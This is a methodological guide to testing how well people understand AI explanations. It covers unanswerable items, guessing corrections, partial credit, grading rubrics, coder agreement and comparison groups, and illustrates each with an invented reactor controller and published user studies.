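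In the study's pilot work, pressing people to answer quickly made them much less accurate, so scores under a tight time limit will reflect speed as well as understanding. Recording the time without limiting it is still worthwhile, because more complicated rules made people take longer to answer but didn't clearly change their accuracy.

### Questions that the explanation does not settle

If the explanations don't show which rule comes first, even a user who has understood all of them can't tell whether the controller will add water or lower the rods at water 15 and temperature 360. A user forced to choose will guess, and the tester will count the guess as knowledge or ignorance. The test should let users give the correct answer, which is that the controller's action can't be determined from the explanations.

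A test should include some questions that the explanation doesn't give enough information to answer. Explanations always leave things out, and an operator who fills a gap with a guess and mistakes it for something the system explained may be worse off than one who knows the gap is there. Ordinary what-if questions don't detect this mistake.

The tester needs a strict rule for deciding which items are unsettled, because people disagree about what an explanation implies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a paper on the explanations language models give, includes an example in which the explanation mentions that humans live for about 80 years and the new question is whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation settled how the model would answer because it implied a comparison of lifespans, while others disagreed because it gave no lifespan for either animal.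 The paper therefore counts a question as unsettled unless the explanation logically entails an answer. When testing users, the tester should apply this rule to everything the users saw, including the AI's decisions.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people recognise such gaps. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of a model that predicted whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of branching questions. The rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Everyone saw four types of explanation:

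- Feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A decision surface, a plot of how the prediction for one patient changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual, a sentence giving changes to two measurements that would have led to a low-risk prediction.
- The model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with its weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of them could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the counterfactual, for example, the other statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors for this person. A counterfactual shows that changing those two measurements would be enough to change the result, but not how much they matter compared with the other five. Participants also rated their confidence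 in each answer from 0 to 100. They could see the explanations while answering, so their answers depended little on memory.

On the settled statements, 85% of participants were right about the decision surface, 68% about feature importance, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They did worse on the open statements for every type of explanation. The best result was 39%, for the counterfactual, and the study's regression implies that the other three were between 20% and 30%. Random guessing among the three answers would have given 33%, so participants were reading things into the explanations rather than just guessing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

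People over-read explanations even when they knew what the explanations contained. Participants who scored high on the settled statements had no statistically significant advantage on the open ones. The two explanations people understood best, feature importance and the decision surface, were also among those they over-read most.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. On the settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly. On the open statements, people who answered wrongly were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanations. This difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself.

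The ranking of the four types of explanation may depend heavily on particular wordings, because each type had only one open statement per model. The open statement for feature importance was that raising a person's BMI and another measurement would increase their predicted risk of diabetes. Many people will have heard that a high BMI is bad for you, and may have answered "true" without inferring anything from the chart. The phrase "most influential" is also vague enough that some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

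A different problem affects the settled statements for the counterfactual, such as the one that changing BMI alone, by the amount in the explanation, would have been enough to lower the risk. The answer key marks this as false, but that follows only if the reader knows that a counterfactual gives the smallest change that works. A participant who didn't know this had good reason to answer "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues' main finding, that people over-read explanations, probably still stands despite these objections because it held for every type of explanation. But a tester who borrows the method should have a second person work through the answer key using only what users will see.

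Every item should offer two extra answers, "The explanation does not settle this" and "I don't know." The first is a claim about the explanation and the second is a report about the user, so offering only one would mix up the two. Most items should still have a definite answer, because otherwise a user can do well by doubting everything.

### Scores, confidence and guessing

Unsettled items need their own score, just as cases at different distances do. Suppose a test has four cases close to the learning cases, four new combinations of inputs and four unsettled items. Ana gets every close case and new combination right but gives a definite answer to all the unsettled items. Ben gets the close cases right and answers "the explanation does not settle this" to everything else. Both score 8 out of 12. Ana knows the rules but reads too much into the explanations. Ben has not learned which rule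 comes first, and his four points on the unsettled items are weak evidence that he can recognize them, since he wrongly gave the same answer to the new combinations. The tester should therefore also report how often users called a question unsettled when it had an answer.

Confidence ratings help separate a false belief from a gap in knowledge. If a user wrongly predicts "lower the rods" at water 15 and temperature 360 with a confidence of 90 out of 100, they have probably got the order of the rules wrong. With a confidence of 35, they may never have learned the order. The two users need different help, but both would get the same score if answers were marked only right or wrong. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and a reason with every prediction.

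The instructions have to define the confidence scale. A user who guesses blindly among three actions should answer 33 if 0 to 100 means the chance of being right, but 0 if it means how sure the user feels. Confidence should stay out of the score itself, because weighting answers by confidence rewards bold people over timid ones who know just as much. Reporting the average confidence of right and wrong answers separately for each type of item is more useful. The reversal in Xuan and colleagues' data would have disappeared in an overall average.

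Guessing needs a correction of its own. Suppose a user knows the answer to a fraction k of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. The expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) × c

and solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

that is, score minus chance, divided by one minus chance. With the controller's three actions, c is 1/3. A score of 90% becomes (0.90 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.85, and a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.10. Somebody who got 40% right looks as if they had learned nearly half of what they needed, but the corrected figure is a tenth.

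The correction matters most when items have different numbers of answers. A raw score of 70% corrects to 0.40 on yes-or-no questions, 0.55 with three answers and 0.60 with four. When two groups take the same items, the correction rescales every score in the same way, so the order of the scores and the statistical tests don't change. But the difference between the groups gets larger. With three answers, the 50 points between 90% and 40% become 0.75, so a corrected difference from one study is not comparable with a raw difference from another.

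A corrected score can be negative. The tester should leave negative scores as they are, because rounding them up to zero would raise the group average and make a group of pure guessers look as if they had learned something. A clearly negative group score also points to a wrong belief, not just a lack of knowledge. For example, the 42% for predictions of the reversed drink-driving app corrects to −0.16.

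The formula assumes that users either know an answer or have no idea, and that those with no idea choose evenly among the options. Neither assumption is quite true, because users can often rule out one action, and common sense makes some answers more attractive than others. An uneven answer key distorts scores even more. If "add water" is correct for eight items out of twelve, a user who always gives that answer scores 67%, which the formula converts to knowing half the test. Lage and colleagues guarded against this by making "yes" and "no" equally common. In their counterfactual questions, they also balanced the four possible sequences of answers before and after the change.

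Another option is to replace theoretical chance with a measured baseline, which also accounts for whatever people can work out from common sense. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people answered counterfactual questions using different types of explanation, with 20 people per type. Those with no explanation scored 48.6% on the test items. Those with explanations from LIME, a method that alters an input slightly and observes how the output changes, scored 69.4%. Using 48.6% as c gives the LIME group a corrected score of (0.694 − 0.486) / (1 − 0.486) = 0.40. A group with explanations from SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, scored 41.4%, or −0.14 after correction. These figures are rough because the groups were small and scores varied widely within them.

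Correcting for guessing cannot remove luck from an individual's score. On a test of ten items with three answers each, about one in five people who guess every answer will get five or more right, and a score of five is still 0.25 after correction. A short test can therefore be used to compare groups, but it is a poor way to certify an individual.

### Near misses and bad misses

Scoring every wrong prediction as zero works tolerably for a system with three actions but poorly for one with dozens. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict the moves of an AI agent in a version of noughts and crosses, with a board of 36 squares and four in a row to win. The participants were in eight groups, which saw different combinations of explanations or none. Each person made four predictions. Ten people got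 the first right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. When nearly everybody is wrong, or nearly everybody is right, the scores can't separate the groups, and the researchers found no significant differences.

Someone who predicted the agent's second-best square had scored the same as someone who predicted its thirteenth-best. Confidence ratings don't repair this, since they grade how sure the user is and not how close the answer was. Koujalgi and colleagues propose to take the grades from the agent, which estimates a value for every possible move before it chooses one. They call their main measure Loss in Value:

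LV = V(â) − V(a)

where â is the action the agent chose, a is the action the user predicted, and V is the agent's own estimate of how good an action is. In the board game, V was the estimated percentage chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A correct prediction has a loss of zero, as does the prediction of a move that the agent rated exactly as highly as the one it played.

The invented controller follows fixed rules and estimates no values, so the measure doesn't apply to it. Suppose the engineers replace it with a version that scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. At water 24 and temperature 330, it scores adding water at 0.48, lowering the rods at 0.46 and waiting at 0.06, so it adds water. A user who predicted "lower the rods" has a loss of 0.48 − 0.46 = 0.02, and a user who predicted "wait" has a loss of 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42, whereas right-or-wrong scoring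 would give both users zero points.

In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues applied the measure to the 69 participants of *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, none of whom had a background in AI. The participants had watched an agent play three games of the same kind and predicted its next move 17 times. The original explanations were used by 34 of them, and the other 35 used a version revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The researchers took the absolute value of the loss, so only the distance between the two moves counted. The sign can matter here because the agent's play included some random noise, which presumably sometimes made it pass over its highest-rated move.

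Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the two versions on only one of the 17 predictions, the last, while Loss in Value showed differences on six. Participants' comments suggested a reason. Many liked the revised version's new display of the five moves that the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. In three of the six cases, the game was continuing much as before, so squares from this list were still good predictions and the display helped. In the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date. The display then misled people, who chose squares from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it.

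The count of six against one is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified the differences by eye from charts of the errors, and some differences would probably appear by chance across 17 predictions. The analysis of the display is more convincing, because people's choices differed significantly and a plausible mechanism could explain why. As in the other studies here, people could consult the explanations while making their predictions, so the results show how they used the display, not what they had retained.

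Partial credit doesn't always fix a badly chosen question either. Koujalgi and colleagues also tried grading predictions by rank, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four and so on. Almost everyone then did well on the second and third predictions, which almost everyone had got wrong before. The groups were still as hard to tell apart, and the only significant difference came from the first prediction.

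An average Loss in Value, like a percentage, means little unless the tester also reports the average loss that random answers would produce. At water 24 and temperature 330, a user who picks one of the three actions at random will have an average loss of (0 + 0.02 + 0.42) / 3, or about 0.15. If all three actions had scores within 0.02 of each other, any prediction would look excellent because its loss would be at most 0.02.

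A small loss can also hide a large misunderstanding. The user who predicted "lower the rods" may believe that temperature always takes priority, and may have had a small loss only because the two scores were close at those values. At water 5 and temperature 330, the same belief might lead to a much larger loss. The loss also reflects how the system rates its options, not how much harm a wrong prediction could do. An operator who expects the rods to go down and walks away may be in serious trouble even if the loss was 0.02. It therefore makes sense to report the loss alongside the percentage of correct predictions.

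For a system without internal values, some questions allow a simpler kind of partial credit, based on how far the answer is from the correct one. If users are asked for the highest water level at which the controller adds water, and the correct answer is 25, an answer of 30 is off by 5 and an answer of 80 is off by 55. The Social Security experiment similarly scored participants by how far their chosen claiming ages were from the correct ones.

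## Writing and grading why questions

A correct prediction shows what a user expects the controller to do, but not how they worked it out. At water 15 and temperature 360, the controller adds water. A user could predict this from any of these beliefs:

- The controller adds water at or below 25, and it checks the water first.
- The controller adds water whenever the reactor is very hot, to cool it.
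- The controller adds water whenever either reading looks abnormal.

Only the belief about checking the water first is true. With a why question, the tester asks users what they believe, and can then tell whether a right answer came from the right rule.

Extra what-if questions can also expose some false beliefs. At water 60 and temperature 350, a user who knows the real rules will predict "lower the rods", while a user with either false belief will predict "add water". But a tester can write such a question only after thinking of the false belief. An open why question can reveal beliefs the tester never considered, such as that the controller takes its three actions in turn.

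Reasons also help explain wrong predictions. A user who predicts "lower the rods" when water is 15 and temperature is 360 because "the water is above 25" has probably misread the number. A user who writes "heat always comes first" has the order of the rules wrong.

A missing reason is harder to interpret, because some users may know more than they can write down. The operators in Berry and Broadbent's experiments got better at controlling a system without getting better at answering questions about it. A tester should therefore not mark a correct prediction wrong because the reason is poor. It is better to report both the percentage of predictions that were right and the percentage that were right for the right reason.

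The tester can ask "Why do you think so?" after a user makes a prediction, or state what the controller did and ask why. If the prediction was wrong, the user will be explaining a decision that the controller never made, which is useful for diagnosis but hard to compare with other users' reasons. Stating the decision gives everyone the same thing to explain, but it also gives away the answer to every similar what-if question, so the tester should collect all predictions before revealing any decisions.

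### What counts as the right reason

An answer key for predictions only needs the system's output. A key for reasons is harder to write because several statements can be true of the same decision.

*Let people fail!*, by Matarese and colleagues, shows why answers to why questions are hard to grade. Its agent chose actions with a decision tree, checking one reading after another against a threshold. When a participant asked why it recommended an action, it cited just one of those checks, where possible one it had not cited before. Its explanations were therefore true but incomplete, and they could differ for the same action. An answer key that required every check would fail users for not assembling a list that the agent never gave them all at once, while a key that accepted any single check would give full marks for an incomplete answer.

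The same choice arises with the invented controller at water 60 and temperature 350. "The temperature is above 320" is true, but the controller would have added water at that temperature if the water had been at 20. The answer key should require every condition the decision depends on, as long as the explanations included those conditions at some point during learning. If they didn't, the tester should accept the partial answer.

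Why-not questions are easier to mark because their answers are narrower. One version of the agent in *Let people fail!* predicted what the participant was about to do and cited a check that distinguished this action from the one the agent suggested. A tester can write an answer key in the same way. At water 60 and temperature 200, the controller waits. The answer to "Why did it not add water?" is "because the water is above 25", and the answer to "Why did it not lower the rods?" is "because the temperature is not above 320". A full answer to "Why did it wait?" needs both reasons, but users who give only one may have had only one alternative in mind. A why-not question names the alternative, so the tester knows which one the user was asked to consider.

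### Open answers, multiple choice and decisive inputs

The table shows three ways to ask for a reason. In each, the user already knows that the controller added water when water was 15 and temperature was 360.

| Format | Item | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | Why did the controller add water rather than lower the rods? | Almost never right |
| Multiple choice | Which of these four statements explains why it added water? | 1 in 4 |
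| Decisive input | Which reading decided the action: the water, the temperature or both? | 1 in 3 |

Open answers give the most information, but they take time to write and grade, and some users will write as little as they can. The answer "Low water" might come from someone who knows the threshold and the order of the rules, or from someone who knows neither. A follow-up such as "How low does it have to be?" helps, but it also reveals that a threshold exists.

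Multiple choice removes the effort of writing and most of the doubt about grading. Its value depends on the wrong options, each of which should match a mistake that somebody might actually make. For this item, the options could be:

- The water is at or below 25, and the controller checks the water first.
- The temperature is above 320, and adding water cools the reactor.
- The controller adds water only when the water is low and the temperature is high.
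- The water reading is lower than the temperature reading.

In a multiple-choice question, a user's wrong choice identifies the mistake. But the correct option states the rule in full, so it can teach users something they had not learned, and they may use it in later questions. Any open questions should therefore come before the multiple-choice ones. The tester can also pilot the open version and take realistic wrong options from people's answers.

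Asking users to choose a reason as well as an action makes them less likely to pass by guessing. A user who guesses among three actions and then among four reasons has a 1 in 12 chance of getting both right if the guesses are independent. In practice they often aren't, since someone who has just predicted "add water" will be drawn to a reason that mentions water.

Asking users to pick the decisive input is the quickest format, and a tester can use it on dozens of cases. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating XAI* that rule-based explanations helped people identify the decisive factor in a system's advice. But the format shows little about whether users understand the rule. A user who picks "water" may wrongly think the threshold is 50, or even that the controller adds water when the tank is full.

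"Decisive" also needs a definition. One option is to call an input decisive if changing it alone could change the action. At water 15 and temperature 360, only the water is decisive, because no temperature would change the action. At water 60 and temperature 350, both inputs are decisive, because less water would make the controller add some and a lower temperature would make it wait. By this definition, the controller has a single decisive input only when the water is at or below 25. A tester who left out the option "both" would force users to give a wrong answer in all other cases.

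For most studies, it makes sense to combine a few open questions with many quicker ones. Open questions about cases where the right rule and competing rules give different answers will reveal what people believe, and quicker questions about many cases will show how consistently they apply those beliefs.

### An early combined test

In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) built a test that combines predictions with reasons. Context-aware systems act on what they sense about a person's situation rather than on commands, so users often can't tell why the system acted. The study starts from five questions that a user might ask such a system. The right-hand column applies them to the invented controller.

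| Question type | Example for the controller |
|---|---|
| What | What did the controller do? |
| Why | Why did it add water? |
| Why not | Why did it not lower the rods? |
| What if | What would it do if the temperature rose to 350? |
| How to | How could I get it to lower the rods? |

Users ask these questions, and Lim and colleagues wanted to know which answers best help people learn how a system works. During learning, participants studied examples of the system's behaviour, and different groups received different kinds of explanation or none.

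The test used both ways of asking why. In the fill-in-the-blank items, participants supplied a missing value and gave a reason for their own answer. In other items, they explained what the system had done, so everyone explained the same decisions.

Why explanations produced better understanding of the system, and more trust in it, than why-not explanations did.

The invented controller suggests one possible reason for the difference in understanding. At water 60 and temperature 200, a full answer to "Why did it wait?" mentions both thresholds, while an answer to "Why did it not add water?" mentions only the threshold for water. Users who see only why-not explanations may therefore have to combine several to get what they could learn from a single why explanation.

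One group could try out what-if inputs and see what the system would do, but this gave no measurable benefit. Experimenting is an efficient way to learn how a system works only for people who choose their experiments well. If readings are whole numbers, a user of the invented controller who already knew that there was one water threshold could find it in about seven tries by keeping the temperature fixed and halving the remaining range of water levels each time. Finding the temperature threshold the same way would take about nine more tries, all with the water above 25. A user who tries values that seem interesting could make as many attempts and learn neither threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence against what-if tools that suggest which inputs to try, or that explain each result as well as show it.

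Lim and colleagues began with a system about exercise and replaced its inputs with abstract ones, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Prior knowledge is an even greater problem for why questions than for predictions. A participant who is asked why a system decided that somebody was exercising could write that the heart beats faster during exercise. That is true whether or not the system uses heart rate, and a grader can't tell whether the participant learned it from the explanations. With abstract inputs, a correct reason has to come from the study's materials.

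Meaningful inputs help people remember rules and notice when a decision is odd. Users of real systems have that help, but participants given abstract inputs do not. Results with abstract inputs are therefore good evidence about which explanations carry more information, but weaker evidence about how much users of a fitness tracker would understand. A tester with enough participants could run both versions, as Celar and Byrne later did with their familiar and unfamiliar apps.

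### Grading with a rubric

Lim and colleagues graded the reasons people wrote on a five-grade rubric, from a guess to a fully correct reason. The table applies the rubric to five invented answers to the question "The water is at 15 and the temperature at 360. Why did the controller add water rather than lower the rods?" The criteria in the last column adapt the grades to this controller.

| Grade | Sample answer | Why it gets this grade |
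|---|---|---|
| Guess or unintelligible | "Not sure, I just picked one." | It gives no reason. |
| Some logic | "Hot reactors need cooling, so it puts more water in." | It gives a reason, but not one based on the controller's thresholds. |
| Inequality | "The water is under 40, which is too low." | It compares the right input with a fixed number, but the number is wrong. |
| Partially correct | "The water is at or below 25." | It has the right threshold but does not say why the heat made no difference. |
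| Fully correct | "The water is at or below 25, and it checks that before the temperature." | It has the threshold and the order of the rules. |

The grade for inequalities is the most useful feature of this rubric. A user who thinks the threshold is 40 understands what kind of rule the controller follows and has only the number wrong. Right-or-wrong grading would give this user the same grade as the one who thinks the controller is cooling the reactor. But the grade for inequalities suits only systems that compare numbers with thresholds. For a system that sorts job applicants by qualification, a tester would need a different middle grade, such as one for answers that name the right input but the wrong category.

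The wording of the question also affects the grades. If the question had been only "Why did the controller add water?", "the water is at or below 25" would have been a complete answer and deserved the top grade. The tester should write the question and the fully correct answer together, then check that the question asks for everything in that answer.

The percentage of answers at each grade shows differences that can be lost when the grades are averaged as numbers from 1 to 5. Averaging treats the steps between grades as equal, but moving from a guess to some logic may take no knowledge of the controller, while moving from a partially to a fully correct answer takes knowledge of the rule order. Two groups could also both average 3 even if everybody in one group had the threshold wrong and the other group was split evenly between guesses and perfect answers.

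### Agreement between coders

Two people should grade the answers independently, without knowing which explanations each participant saw. They can start with a small batch, discuss where they differ and revise the rubric. They then grade a new batch separately to test the revised rubric.

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese and colleagues asked participants before the experiment to describe how a nuclear power plant works, and two students sorted the descriptions into three levels of prior knowledge. The lowest level included both people who gave no information and people who gave incorrect information. Combining them was reasonable for checking that the groups started out alike, but it would work poorly in a test of understanding, because false beliefs and missing knowledge need different remedies. The paper does not report how often the two students agreed.

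Simple percentages exaggerate agreement if most answers deserve the same grade. Suppose two coders mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. They agree that 70 are correct and 10 are incorrect, and they disagree on 20, with each coder accepting 10 that the other rejects. Their agreement is 80%. But each coder accepted 80 of the answers, so two people who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

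κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing. A kappa of 0.375 means that the coders achieved only about three-eighths of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is too little for a test whose results depend on their judgement. For a rubric with ordered grades, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between the top and the bottom.

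High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, because two coders can share a bias. The likeliest bias is in favour of people who write well. Consider these answers to the question about water 15 and temperature 360:

- "The controller is designed to preserve thermal stability, so it introduces coolant first and reserves the rods for situations in which milder measures have failed."
- "water 25 or less, that one goes first".

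The long answer sounds expert but is wrong, while the short one meets every requirement for the top grade. A hurried coder might grade the long answer higher, an error that would especially favour educated people and native speakers. If one group in a study happened to include more of them, its explanations would look better than they were.

A checklist reduces this risk. For the same question, coders can record whether the answer mentions the water, gives the threshold as 25, says that the water rule comes first, and includes anything false. They then work out the grade from these four entries without judging the answer as a whole. The checklist also settles how to grade answers that give both a true reason and a false one, which coders tend to grade generously when they go by general impression. Users who have trouble writing could answer aloud or complete a sentence such as "It adds water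 when ___, even if ___".

A language model can grade far more answers than two people can, but it needs the same checks as a human coder. The tester should first have people grade a sample, then compare the model's grades with theirs separately for each grade and each group of participants, because good overall agreement can hide a tendency to grade one group too generously. The sample should include polished wrong answers and clumsy right ones, like the pair above. If the model grades those badly, asking it to fill in the checklist entry by entry may work better than asking for a grade. The tester should also keep the model and its instructions the same throughout the study, since a change could be mistaken for a difference between participants.

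### Turning learned rules into a score

Grades for individual answers don't directly show how much of a system a user has learned. Matarese and colleagues proposed an information power formula to measure this in their plant assessment. It is the weighted sum of the fractions of rules learned, multiplied by the AI model's accuracy.

Suppose the engineers give the invented controller a pressure gauge and some extra rules. It now has two rules about water, one about temperature and four about pressure. A user has learned one rule of each kind. The three inputs have equal weights, and the model's accuracy is 0.9.

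| Input | Rules learned | Fraction | Weight | Fraction × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Temperature | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Pressure | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 |

The last column adds up to 0.583, and 0.583 × 0.9 gives an information power of 0.525.

The score depends first on what counts as learning a rule. If the user also knows that the controller opens a valve at high pressure, but gives the wrong threshold, a strict grader counts one pressure rule and a lenient grader counts two, which raises the score from 0.525 to 0.6. The formula doesn't specify which count to use, so the experimenter has to choose, and a score means little unless the study also publishes its questions and grading rules.

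Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *How informative is your XAI?*, describe the method in more detail and explain that the formula includes accuracy so that models that make better suggestions score higher. This can rank two systems in the wrong order as teaching tools. If users learn 60% of the rules of a model with an accuracy of 0.95, and 80% of the rules of a model with an accuracy of 0.70, the scores are 0.57 and 0.56, so the system whose users learned less scores higher. When a tester compares two kinds of explanation for the same model, accuracy multiplies both scores equally and can't change their order.

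It is also unclear what accuracy means for a system that controls a plant. A model that labels photographs is accurate if its labels match the true ones, but a controller has no list of correct actions to match. The agent in the plant assessment learned by trial and reward, and *How informative is your XAI?* does not define accuracy for such an agent. A tester would do better to leave accuracy out of the formula and report the system's performance separately.

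When every input has the same weight, a rule counts for less if it shares its input with other rules. In the example, the only temperature rule is worth a third of the total before the adjustment for accuracy, while each of the four pressure rules is worth a twelfth. If every rule counted equally, the user would have learned 3 of 7, or 0.429, and multiplying by 0.9 would give a score of 0.386 instead of 0.525. Neither weighting is wrong in itself. A temperature rule that prevents a meltdown may well deserve more weight than a minor pressure rule, but because it is more important, not because fewer rules share its input.

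The weights in the 2025 paper are meant to reflect how hard the rules are to learn. The paper uses equal weights for simplicity, but suggests that testers could also derive them from how often users interact with the system about each input. If a user asks only what the agent would do, the interaction counts towards the input that affected the suggestion. If the user then asks why, it counts towards the input that the explanation mentioned.

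This would make the weights depend on the explanations under test. *Let people fail!* compared ordinary explanations with contrastive ones that took account of what the participant was about to do. Among people who learned with a computer, temperature was the topic of 22% of the ordinary explanations but only 7% of the contrastive ones, while water level was the topic of 19% of the ordinary explanations and 30% of the contrastive ones. Weights based on these topics would differ between the groups, so two people who had learned the same rules would get different scores. Frequent questions about an input may also mean that it is interesting or alarming, not that its rules are hard. A tester who wants weights based on difficulty can get them from a separate pilot group, and should then use the same weights for every group in the main study.

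The two accounts of the formula also differ on which rules to count. Matarese's doctoral thesis, *XAI in HRI* (2023), defines the formula's inputs as features of the model. The 2025 paper defines them as features of the environment, assuming that an AI that has mastered a task must reflect the task's rules in its actions. That assumption is doubtful. "Lowering the safety rods stops the reaction" is a fact about the invented plant, whereas "the controller lowers the rods above 320" describes one particular controller, since another could run the same plant well with a threshold of 310. A score that mixes the two kinds of rule cannot show whether users understand the AI.

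The formula applies only to systems with countable rules. The 2025 paper also restricts it to deterministic systems, which always take the same action in the same situation, and to users without previous knowledge of the task. The paper suggests that testers could still use the method with explanations that rank or highlight inputs, by measuring how well those explanations indirectly convey the task's rules.

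*Let people fail!* used the assessment with 55 participants, but its main text reports only the percentage of correct test answers, not information power scores. *How informative is your XAI?* provides code for the simulated plant and a multiple-choice test, but no participants' scores. A tester who scored 0.525 therefore could not tell from either paper whether that was high or low.

A list of the rules, with the percentage of users who learned each one, avoids most of these difficulties. It requires no weights or accuracy figure, and it shows designers which explanation to rewrite. If 90% of users know that the controller adds water at or below 25, but only 30% know that it checks the water before the temperature, the explanations need to cover the order of the rules in more detail.

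## Running a fair comparison

A user who can state the controller's rules at the end of a study may have learned them from the explanations, worked them out from the decisions alone, or guessed them before the study began. To find out how much the explanations contributed, the tester needs to test users before they start learning and include a comparison group that learns from the same cases without explanations.

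Suppose both groups take a test of 12 items about the controller, once before learning and once after, with these average scores:

| Group | First test | Final test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Without explanations | 5 | 8 | 3 |

People who saw the explanations gained four items and people who saw only the decisions gained three, so the explanations account for one item. A tester who ran only the first group would credit the explanations with all four.

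The first test also shows whether the two groups started level. If the group given explanations had started at 6 and the other at 5, the same final scores would mean that both groups gained three items and the explanations added nothing. Random assignment makes a head start like this unlikely in large groups, but not in small ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 items, two groups of 20 will start at least one item apart about one time in five.

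### The order of the phases

A study with both safeguards runs in this order:

1. **First test.** Users predict the system's decisions for unseen cases, without explanations or feedback.
2. **Learning phase.** Each group works through the same learning cases under its own condition.
3. **Final test.** The tester removes the explanations, and users predict again without feedback.
4. **Delayed test.** If lasting knowledge matters, users return days, weeks or months later and answer new questions, again without help.

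Participants would learn from any feedback they got on either of the first two tests. The tester can use the same items in both tests, which keeps the difficulty equal, or use two sets of items, giving half the participants one set first and the other half the other set first, then swapping.

Scores from the learning phase can't replace the final test. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) includes an experiment with 221 participants. People who received only an AI's explanation for each decision benefited far more during the learning phase than people who received explanations as feedback (0.422 against 0.144 on the study's measure), but the two groups learned about equally (0.342 and 0.320). A replication with 270 people supported these conclusions.

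Hase and Bansal provide an early example of how to measure change in users' ability to predict a model's behavior. In one version of their study, users looked at 16 of a model's decisions without explanations, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the other version, users predicted how the model would treat altered inputs, first without and then with explanations of its decisions on the original inputs. The study tested five kinds of explanation with 29 students, ten of whom took part twice.

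Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME explanations raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Explanations that compared the case with a similar known one raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.53 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 18). Since Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, one would probably have passed the 5% threshold even if no explanation had helped.

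Practice could explain some of the improvement between rounds, which Hase and Bansal attribute entirely to the explanations. In the first version, users saw the 16 decisions a second time, and in both versions they took the same test twice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice alone improved scores. Hase and Bansal did consider regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score unusually low once to score closer to average the next time. The largest gains came from groups that had started above average or very near it, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the main results.

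A final test on the same day can't show what users will know in a month. People can also perform better with help without gaining lasting knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after the release of ChatGPT, students did better on mathematics word problems when they worked unsupervised, but worse on supervised tests where they couldn't use AI. The study compared different years, so other changes may have contributed.

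A delayed test needs a comparison group as much as an immediate one does. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could be due to reliance on the AI, boredom, or harder claims in later weeks.

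The immediate test gives participants practice, which may improve their scores on the delayed test. A tester with enough participants can give some of them only the delayed test. The tester should also check how many people from each group come back, because those who learned little may be less willing to return.

### What each comparison group isolates

The right comparison group depends on what the tester wants to attribute to the explanations.

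| Comparison group | What it gets during learning | What the difference in scores shows |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The same cases and decisions | The effect of adding explanations, including the extra reading and attention |
| Explanation without content | A sentence such as "The controller chose the best action" | The effect of the information in the explanations |
| Different explanation, equal information | The same facts in another form, such as a dialogue instead of a report | The effect of the form |
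| No AI | The plant, but no controller | The effect of the AI and its explanations together |

A group with no AI is most useful for studying how well people do the task itself. Matarese and colleagues included a self-taught group in their nuclear plant experiment. Such a group is less useful for questions about the controller, because people who have never seen it can only answer from common sense, which the first test already measures.

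An explanation without content has to be a credible substitute for the real one, so it should match it in length, style and time on screen. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers, 0.7% of those it covered, that tested their claims on people. Many of them asked simple questions, such as whether a new explanation was better than a clearly worse one with grammatical errors or flawed logic. People may prefer the new explanation just because it is better written.

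Giving each group equal information is difficult because explanations that seem to differ only in form can also differ in content. Suppose the controller lowers the rods when the water is at 60 and the temperature is at 350. One group reads "because the temperature is above 320", and another reads "it would have added water if the water had been at or below 25". Only the second group can infer that low water takes priority over heat. If that group does better on cases with low water and high temperature, the reason may be this extra fact rather than the counterfactual form.

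### Empty and actionable explanations

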